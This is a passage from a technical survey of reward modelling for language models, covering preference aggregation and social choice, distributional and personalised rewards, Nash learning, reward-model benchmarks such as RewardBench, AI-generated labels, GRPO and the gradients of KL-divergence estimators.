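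This gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the general point from results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Raters paid by the hour who never see the resulting model have little to gain from lying, but users who rate a product's answers might.

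A pooled score also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most customers and much worse for those who need the money.

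Pooled choices can mislead more when raters are more careful. Suppose 80 per cent of customers have high incomes and gain 0.02 from other content, while the remaining 20 per cent gain 1 from information about the grant. If everyone always picks what they prefer, the other content wins 80 per cent of comparisons. If each person instead follows a Bradley–Terry model in which the gains are multiplied by 5, the high-income customers choose almost at random, and the grant information wins 58 per cent of comparisons. The pooled result now partly reflects the strength of people's preferences, because those with weaker preferences choose less consistently.

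Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this into a general bound. They assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number $c$. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. For RLHF and DPO without a KL constraint, the distortion is at least about $c$ when $c$ is large. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially in $c$ or be unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare. In the admissions example with $c = 250$, the pooled choices favour the other content, and the average utility is 0.016 when it could have been 0.2, a ratio of 12.5. These worst-case bounds don't show how much utility real assistants lose.

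In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward learning against standard requirements for voting rules. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, as it is when developers train only the final layer of a reward model. Under this assumption, Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can violate even the requirement that when everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher.

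Suppose 60 per cent of raters strongly prefer long answers, 40 per cent strongly prefer short ones, and all of them mildly prefer accuracy. The dataset has two kinds of pair. In one, the first answer is longer by one unit and equally accurate. In the other, the first answer is longer by two units and more accurate by one. Every rater chooses by length in both, so the first answer wins 60 per cent of the time in each. If $w_L$ and $w_A$ are the weights on length and accuracy, the fit requires $w_L = 0.405$ and $2w_L + w_A = 0.405$, so $w_A$ is −0.405. The reward model therefore penalises accuracy, even though every rater prefers it. Enough comparisons between answers of equal length would correct this.

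Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that meets these requirements. Cyclic majorities, which no set of scores can represent, are a separate difficulty.

### Rewards that represent disagreement

A score near zero for the difference between two responses can mean that nobody cares or that half the raters love each one. Distributional reward models try to tell these apart. The version by Zhang and colleagues predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response's reward. The difference between two responses then has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance

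$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A \sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ allows for raters judging similar responses similarly. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 as a significant preference. If the means are equal and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts 68 per cent ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20 per cent ties, and 45 per cent of raters will significantly prefer one response or the other.

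The researchers trained several kinds of 8-billion-parameter reward model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models predicted nearly as strong a preference on diverging pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label. In principle these models should have learned to predict a small reward gap for a diverging pair, but for a new pair they would have to recognise from the text alone that people will disagree.

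| | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Detection is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed, so guessing gives 0.5. The distributional models are clearly better at this than the standard ones and lose little or no accuracy, but they are still weak detectors because they get a third of these comparisons wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave training a policy on these rewards to future work.

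A developer with such a model must still decide what to do with the spread in its predicted scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues penalised it by judging each response by the low end of its predicted range. They trained on Anthropic's combined data, in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict over dangerous requests. The penalty made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The same penalty would also favour a bland poem over a divisive one.

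### Rewards for groups and individuals

Instead of predicting the spread, a reward model can take the rater into account. The simplest method gives each rater $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$, unrelated to the KL coefficient:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

This suits raters who differ in care or expertise, but it assumes one scale of quality. Someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones would look unreliable. Liu and colleagues describe extensions in which reliability depends on the type of prompt, since a rater may know programming but not medicine.

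Personalised reward models can score the same response differently for different people. In one design that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is $v^\top \Theta\, \phi(x, y)$, where $v$ is a list of facts about the person, $\phi$ is a list of features of the response, and the matrix $\Theta$ determines how much each feature matters to each kind of person. With 20 facts and 4,096 features, $\Theta$ has about 82,000 parameters to learn. Restricting it to rank 2, which means that people differ along only two underlying dimensions, reduces this to about 8,200.

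Personalisation is the only one of these approaches that can give both sides of the 60–40 split what they want. But it requires either many comparisons from each person or facts about them that predict their taste, and those facts may be private or encourage stereotypes. A reward fitted to one person would also reflect their wish to be agreed with.

*Beyond Consensus* recommends modelling individuals and groups separately, because they call for different ways of sharing data between raters. Modelling groups raises the question of how to weigh them against each other. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst. If one group gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other group does the reverse, the best policy gives each answer half the time. This is true whether the groups are 60 and 40 per cent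 of the population or 99 and 1 per cent, so the outcome depends heavily on who counts as a group. It also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the second group's rewards were twice as large, the policy would give A two thirds of the time, because the second group would need less of B to reach the same reward. We cannot tell from comparisons within each group whether its members care twice as much or just answer more consistently.

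### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the assumption that each response has a score. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that people prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. Without a KL penalty, the goal is

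$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, even for cycles. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 60 per cent prefer C to A, a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time loses to nothing.

In the earlier example where the Borda count favoured B, Nash learning chooses A, which beats each rival. Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning's distortion is at most about $c/2$, the lowest worst-case bound any method can achieve. They also find that this bound holds regardless of which pairs people compare or how strict the KL constraint is. But Nash learning does not protect minorities. If 60 per cent prefer A to B, its only solution is to always give A, and in the admissions example with decisive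 customers it drops the Pell Grant, as RLHF does. Nash learning is also harder to train, because the policy must improve against an opponent that changes with it.

The evidence for most of these alternatives comes from simulated raters, whose preferences the researchers defined themselves. Zhang and colleagues point this out about earlier work on personalised, distributional and max-min methods. A method that recovers two invented groups may fail on real people, who don't divide so neatly. Liu and colleagues leave open when sparse and conflicting comparisons contain enough information to recover a group's or an individual's preferences.

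### The case for one written standard

A developer can also write a standard for good answers and train raters to apply it. Disagreement then counts as error by definition. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements, reports that its researchers and annotators disagreed about how a model should handle subjects such as gun control and about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful. The paper attributes this to overly simple criteria for judging harm. After the researchers changed their approach, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15 per cent.

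A written standard has advantages where a model should behave consistently. If 40 per cent of raters would help with a dangerous request, few people would want the model to comply 40 per cent of the time. Users can also read a written rule and object to it, whereas nobody chose to combine anonymous contractors' preferences by Borda count. A standard can also specify how the model should handle disagreement, for example by asking what the user meant when a prompt has several readings.

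High agreement shows that raters follow a standard, but the standard may still be wrong. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains separate models for helpfulness and harm, accepted a batch of labels only if at least 90 per cent of a checked sample matched the researchers' judgement. The researchers did not aim for 100 per cent, partly because of the cost and partly because it could introduce their own biases into the data.

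The choice can depend on the kind of disagreement. Length and format were among the most common reasons for disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples, and a user can settle both by asking for a short answer or a list. A developer could train the model to follow such requests without deciding which taste is correct. That does not work for disputes over whether to refuse, because the answer may affect people other than the user.

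## From 2024: testing reward models and replacing human labels

A reward model may learn its labels badly, whether they follow a written standard or record raters' own tastes. Training a policy to find out is expensive, so developers test the reward model first. They set aside some comparisons before training it, then count how often it gives the preferred response the higher score.

Disagreement among raters limits this accuracy. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the first response in every pair, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will match only 70 per cent of individual labels. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling at 60 to 70 per cent for older test sets such as Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summaries. Good reward models are hard to distinguish from very good ones near such a ceiling.

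### RewardBench

To avoid the ceiling, Lambert and colleagues collected 2,985 pairs in which one response is better for a reason that people can verify, such as a bug or a false statement. The chat section has 358 pairs, many of which compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. Another 456 pairs contain trick questions, or responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt. The 740 safety pairs test whether the reward model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a helpful answer when a request is harmless but contains alarming words. The other 1,431 pairs cover mathematics and code. Guessing gives 50 per cent on these pairs. The overall score also includes the older test sets at half weight.

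ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, led the paper's ranking with a score of 89.0. The researchers also tested how well the implicit rewards of DPO policies ranked the pairs. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 ranked 97.5 per cent of the chat pairs correctly but only 52.8 per cent of those in the older test sets, so an implicit reward can fail on text unlike its training data.

Reward models soon scored close to the maximum on RewardBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists one that scores 95.0 there but only 71.1 on RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer substance to style. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that RM-Bench includes subtle errors and makes some of the worse responses look more polished. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports separate results for easy pairs and for hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the better style.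 A 27-billion-parameter model from the company Skywork, which scores 94.3 on RewardBench, gets 88.9 per cent of the easy pairs right but only 42.1 per cent of the hard ones, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder in two ways. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from tests of language models, which makes it hard to tell whether a reward model has learned to judge responses or has seen similar questions before. In most sections, the reward model must also pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

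Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The format alone could explain much of the drop. A reward model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 90 per cent of the time would score it above all three only 73 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

Sections differ in how they establish the correct answer. For factuality, two language models must independently agree on whether a response is accurate. For precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u, a program checks whether the response complies. The researchers checked every mathematics and safety example by hand.

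A section called Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model scores red at 6, green at 2 and brown at 1. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is 4, while the gap between green and brown is 1. Policy optimisation would then do more to make every answer "red" than to remove wrong answers. Scores of 3, 2.8 and 1 would avoid this and get a higher Ties score.

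An 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has the highest score in the researchers' table. The other models below are general language models that act as judges. The GPT-4o scores come from the comparison in *VERA* (2026).

| | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 56.8 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 33.1 |
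| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 62.3 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 72.9 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 64.9 |

These general models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 81.1 for Qwen3.5-27B as an ordinary judge and 85.0 with the paper's method, which is less than a point above Skywork's score.

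Benchmark scores can also mislead when developers tune their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers had optimised for the first version.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

A reward model benchmark is useful to developers if it predicts how good the resulting policy will be. Malik and colleagues tested this for best-of-n by using 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt. The prompts came from tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected.

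Reinforcement learning gave a different result when the researchers used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but all those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the level of DPO.

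Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse. They had started from a different branch of the model family than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the KL coefficient did not remove the gap caused by the different starting point. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

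Other studies found that accuracy is a poor guide to RLHF results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the mismatch a "proxy gap" and reports that its benchmark, which tests preferences specific to a person, predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. That claim needs confirmation from researchers who did not design the benchmark.

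### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason for the mismatch. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. Take a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response, where raising the number makes the response more likely. The gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

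$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big)$$

The sum of the squares of these terms is at most the variance of the reward over the policy's responses. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. The KL penalty does not help at the start of training, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference model.

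Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, and A is better than B, which is better than C. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, in the correct order. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0, so it wrongly ranks C above B. Both push the policy towards A, but the less accurate model pushes 100 times harder.

Multiplying the small scores by 100 would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A common scale doesn't help if a reward model uses most of its range on text the policy never writes. For example, it might score gibberish at −1 and every sensible answer between 0.98 and 1. Dividing by the spread of scores on the policy's answers would make the steps larger but also magnify any errors in those small differences.

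The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound that scales as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound increases tenfold. This applies to both the true reward and the learned one. They also prove, for the simplified policy above, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast if it happens to score a good response much higher than everything else. Variance depends on the policy's responses, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

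To test the theory, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five reward models on its choices. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, with the scores closer together but in the same order. The table shows three of the five learned models, the compressed reward and the true reward.

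| | All pairs from the policy | Half | None | Squeezed true reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 0.555 | 0.314 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | 63.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation.

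After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The comparison included a perfectly accurate reward that the researchers had made slow on purpose, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

A further experiment with four public reward models shows why variance alone is not enough. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but no matching increase in the true reward.

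This account fits the results of Malik and colleagues. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. In PPO, the policy also has to learn from the differences between scores, and its outputs change as it learns.

### Labels from language models

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, from December 2022, replaced some of the human labels with a model's judgements. The researchers wrote a short list of principles in plain language. A model answered harmful prompts, used a principle to criticise its answers and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. For the reinforcement learning stage, a model compared two responses using a principle and gave the probability that each was better. These probabilities became the harmlessness labels for the reward model,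 while the helpfulness labels still came from people.

A label of this kind can express doubt. If the labelling model gives the first response a probability $q$ of being better, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

$$-q \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1 - q) \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

At $q = 0.8$ the label has the same effect as an 80–20 split among raters, and the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 4, or 1.39.

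In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and model labels and found that people liked the resulting summaries and dialogue about equally well. This supports using model labels for similar tasks, but it doesn't show that the labels are right where people and models share a bias, such as a preference for length. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on a stronger model's labels is also limited by that model's ability.

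*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses both people and language models to curate preference data. Its dataset has 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People verified the quality of some of the data, and language models used this human guidance to curate far more pairs than people could check. The researchers trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They report that the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average across seven benchmarks, and that an 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open models on all seven.

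The largest improvement is in judging responses on substance rather than style. Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 80,000 pairs, got 49.3 per cent of the hard RM-Bench pairs right, according to *Patterning in Practice*. A new model of the same size scored 86.5 per cent, and a version trained on the 40-million-pair set scored 93.5 per cent. The new models had more data and a different curation method, so these scores don't show how much each contributed.

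When many developers reuse the same data, their reward models may share errors. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that a 70-billion-parameter model with a RewardBench score of 95.0 was trained on data related to that used for Skywork's earlier model, so the two would make a weak ensemble.

### Writing a critique before the verdict

An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, but a generative reward model reads the prompt and two responses, writes a critique of each response, and then names the better one. The model generates its verdict as a continuation of the critiques, so a calculation mistake it has noted there can affect the verdict. Developers can also sample several critiques and take a majority vote of the verdicts, though this takes more computing.

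The extra text has not always led to better scores. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, two generative reward models with 32 billion parameters score 71.0 and 70.1 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork's model, with 8 billion, scores 84.1. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which uses long answers, ordinary reward models also took most of the top places, and strong general models were mostly in the middle.

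A critique can also be wrong when the verdict is right. For example, a judge may prefer the correct solution because it is neatly laid out, then invent an error in the other one. Counting correct verdicts would not reveal this, but a policy trained on the judge might learn to produce neat layouts. *R-Align* (2026) checked the reasons as well as the verdicts. Across several generative reward models, verdict accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the trained policies. On one dataset, a score that also required sound reasons correlated with policy quality at 0.947.

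Language models used as judges have biases of their own, and some change their verdict when the same responses appear in a different order. *VERA* therefore averages its RewardBench 2 results over four orders. In one of its tests, an 8-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts across orders 89.9 per cent of the time, but only 85.8 per cent after the researchers adapted it to new judgements. Adaptation also cut the average safety accuracy of judges of this size from 81 to 50 per cent, so an improvement on one kind of judgement can hide a loss on another.

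Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tend to recognise and favour their own writing. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, however, PPO worked best when the reward model and the policy had the same origin. A judge closely related to the policy may therefore give a better training signal, but it may also reward the policy's existing habits.

### Splitting a judgement into checks

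A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of criteria. The judge gives the response a result $s_m$ for each criterion $m$, and a rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines them:

$$r(x, y) = \mathcal{A}(s_1, \dots, s_M)$$

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever and wants an answer of under 100 words. The rubric might give three points for correct medical facts, two for saying when to call a doctor and one for length. A good answer that is too long gets five points out of six, or 0.83. A short answer that says when to call a doctor but gives the wrong dose of medicine gets 0.5, which seems too generous. A developer could set the reward to zero for any medical error. Rubrics make such decisions visible, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and their weights.

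Chen and colleagues give the judge a written procedure along with rubrics, reference answers, checking programs and rules for combining evidence. The judge identifies the criteria that apply to the prompt, opens only the relevant material, runs any useful checks and records the evidence for each criterion. A fixed rule then extracts the final score or choice from this record.

With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, this raised the average on three benchmarks from 83.9 to 86.2. Pasting the same material into the prompt lowered the average to 81.0, so the benefit came from selecting and organising the material. Access to a programming tool alone made almost no difference.

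The method helped most with detailed instructions. On a test where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference ranking and 0 means no relation, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.13. The Qwen judge scored 0.41 without the method and 0.52 with it. The effect on a trained policy was smaller. The policy averaged 45.9 on three instruction-following tests, compared with 44.7 for one trained on the same prompts with an earlier checking method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge needs more computation than a reward model that processes a response once.

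### Improving a reward model on the policy's own outputs

Collecting online labels from people is expensive. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed SAVE, a method that updates the reward model during reinforcement learning without new labels from people or another judge.

The reward model has a second output, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. At each step, the policy writes several responses. The software subtracts the predicted average from each response's score and discards responses whose scores are too close to it. It then trains the reward model to move the remaining high scores further above the average and the low scores further below it. It scores the same responses again with the updated reward model and uses the new scores to train the policy.

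Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5, and the predicted average is 1.0. Their differences from the average are 1.0, 0.2, −0.1 and −1.5. The software applies the logistic function to the size of each difference, which gives 0.73, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.82, and keeps responses above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, it keeps only the first and last. The threshold falls to 0.5 during training, at which point it would keep all four.

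The method raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3, while further training on existing preference data raised it to 76.4. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7 per cent for a policy trained with the original.

The labels in this method come from the reward model's own scores, so they contain no new information about what people want. If the model overrates long answers, it will label them as good and may become more confident in the mistake. By contrast, the online labels that Bai and colleagues collected let people correct such errors.

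The results also depend on the details of the method. When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned average with the actual average of the sampled scores, benchmark accuracy fell to about 69 per cent, even though both estimate the same quantity. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave almost no improvement. They say this is because the pairing forces the scores apart even when both responses are correct, so the reward model learns superficial differences. They tested only policies with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They also used a language model to judge the responses, and say that studies with human raters would give stronger evidence.

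## 2024 to 2026: the KL penalty reconsidered

For some tasks, developers do not need a reward model. A program can compare the policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run its code against unit tests, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes training on such verifiable rewards as the dominant way to improve a language model's reasoning.

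One argument for the KL penalty is that a reward model's scores are unreliable on text unlike its training data. Verifiable rewards weaken this argument, because a program that checks for a known correct answer works equally well on any text. By 2026 several developers had dropped the penalty, and researchers had found that a popular way of computing it did not penalise what its users intended.

### Comparing responses within a group

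The value model in PPO is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the reward arrives only at the last token and the value model has to be accurate at every earlier one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave these reasons for replacing it with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ depends on how its reward compares with the others:

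$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

If the policy answers a question four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer in 64 is correct, its advantage is 7.9, so rare successes are reinforced much more strongly. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the question. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whereas PPO tries to estimate which tokens mattered.

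DeepSeekMath trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 responses to each. It still used a learned reward model, but many later projects combined GRPO with a direct check of the answer. With a direct check and no KL penalty, the policy is the only one of PPO's four networks that training needs to keep in memory.

GRPO also moved the KL penalty. In InstructGPT the penalty was part of the reward, so it affected the policy through the advantages. GRPO keeps it out of the advantages and subtracts it directly from the objective for each token:

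$$\text{PPO's clipped term} \;-\; \beta\,(\rho_t - 1 - \ln \rho_t)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, which is not the ratio that PPO clips. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.04. The expression in brackets estimates the KL divergence, and the software now differentiates it along with the rest of the loss.

### Three estimates of one divergence

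The KL divergence is an average over every token the policy might produce, but training usually looks only at the token it did produce. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, described three estimates for this situation in a 2020 blog post:

$$k_1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho$$

If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to produce a token, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.693, 0.240 and 0.193. The important quantity is each estimate's average over many tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The KL divergence is then 0.335 nats.

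| | A ($\rho = 0.5$) | B ($\rho = 3$) | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −1.099 | 0.335 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.603 | 0.313 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.901 | 0.335 |

The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition. $k_3$ has the same average because $\rho$ averages to 1 under the policy, so the added $\rho - 1$ averages to zero. The average of $k_2$ is slightly off, but the error shrinks as the two distributions get closer. $k_3$ has the advantage that it is never negative and fluctuates less, with a standard deviation of 0.28 in this example, compared with 0.72 for $k_1$.

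### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating an accurate estimate of the divergence can still move the policy in the wrong direction. The average estimate depends on both the estimate for each token and how often the policy produces that token, and changing the policy's parameters changes both. Differentiating a loss computed on sampled tokens captures only the change in the estimates.

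For $k_1$, the first effect is zero on average, because the gradient of $-\ln \rho$ is $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero under the policy. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore put the penalty in the reward and use the ordinary policy gradient, which accounts for the second effect. Putting $k_1$ in the loss instead adds noise but no penalty.

In the two-token example, let the parameter be the log-odds of A. The true gradient of the KL divergence is 0.287, which is positive, so a training step lowers the odds of A and moves the policy back towards the reference model. When each estimate is differentiated as a loss, the average gradient is 0 for $k_1$, 0.287 for $k_2$ and 0.400 for $k_3$. So $k_2$ has the right gradient even though its value is slightly wrong. The gradient for $k_3$ is that of the forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which GRPO had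 been penalising at each token.

The forward KL has a different optimum. Treating the whole response as one action, Tang and Munos give it as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda - r(x, y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the earlier case with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C and scores of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the reverse KL gives C 99.99 per cent of the time. Under the forward KL it gives C 94.6 per cent of the time, B 2.9 per cent and A 2.5 per cent. Some developers might prefer the extra variety, but they would be getting it by accident. It comes entirely from the $\rho - 1$ in $k_3$, which is there only to reduce noise. Doubling that part would leave the average estimate correct and double the strength of the penalty.

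Long responses cause a further problem, because an early token affects which tokens follow and therefore how far the policy later diverges from the reference model. A loss that treats each token separately does not account for this effect, even if it uses $k_2$. The penalty in the reward can account for it, because the advantage of an early token includes later rewards.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three gradients. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that the gradient of $k_2$ is correct only if the current policy generated the responses, and is biased if an older version did.

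### What the choice did in training

Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward, the one correct combination. It was often unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, presumably because of the added noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every penalty strength they tried.

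The two-token example suggests why. The policy produces B too rarely, yet B's $k_3$ is 0.901, compared with 0.193 for A. Using $k_3$ as a penalty in the reward therefore discourages B and pushes the policy further from the reference model. The average gradient is −0.113, when it should be 0.287.

GRPO's combination, with $k_3$ in the loss, trained stably but gave worse results than $k_1$ in the reward, which has the correct gradient. At $\beta = 0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward scored 6 per cent higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests with the 7-billion-parameter model, and 19 per cent higher on college science questions unlike the training data. With the other model, it scored 16 per cent higher on mathematics and 4 per cent higher on science. The evidence that a correct gradient helps is fairly good, but there is no consistent evidence that it helps most on unfamiliar tasks. Both methods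 gave better results with a weaker penalty.

The stability of $k_3$ in the loss may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested the KL estimates on diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. Using $k_3$ caused spikes in the gradient, and training was stable only with $k_2$.

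### Recipes without a penalty

Even when the reward is correct, a KL penalty can keep the optimal policy from reliably solving a problem. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. At $\beta = 0.2$, the closed-form optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^5$, or about 148, so it solves the problem only 13 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, the optimal policy would solve it every time.

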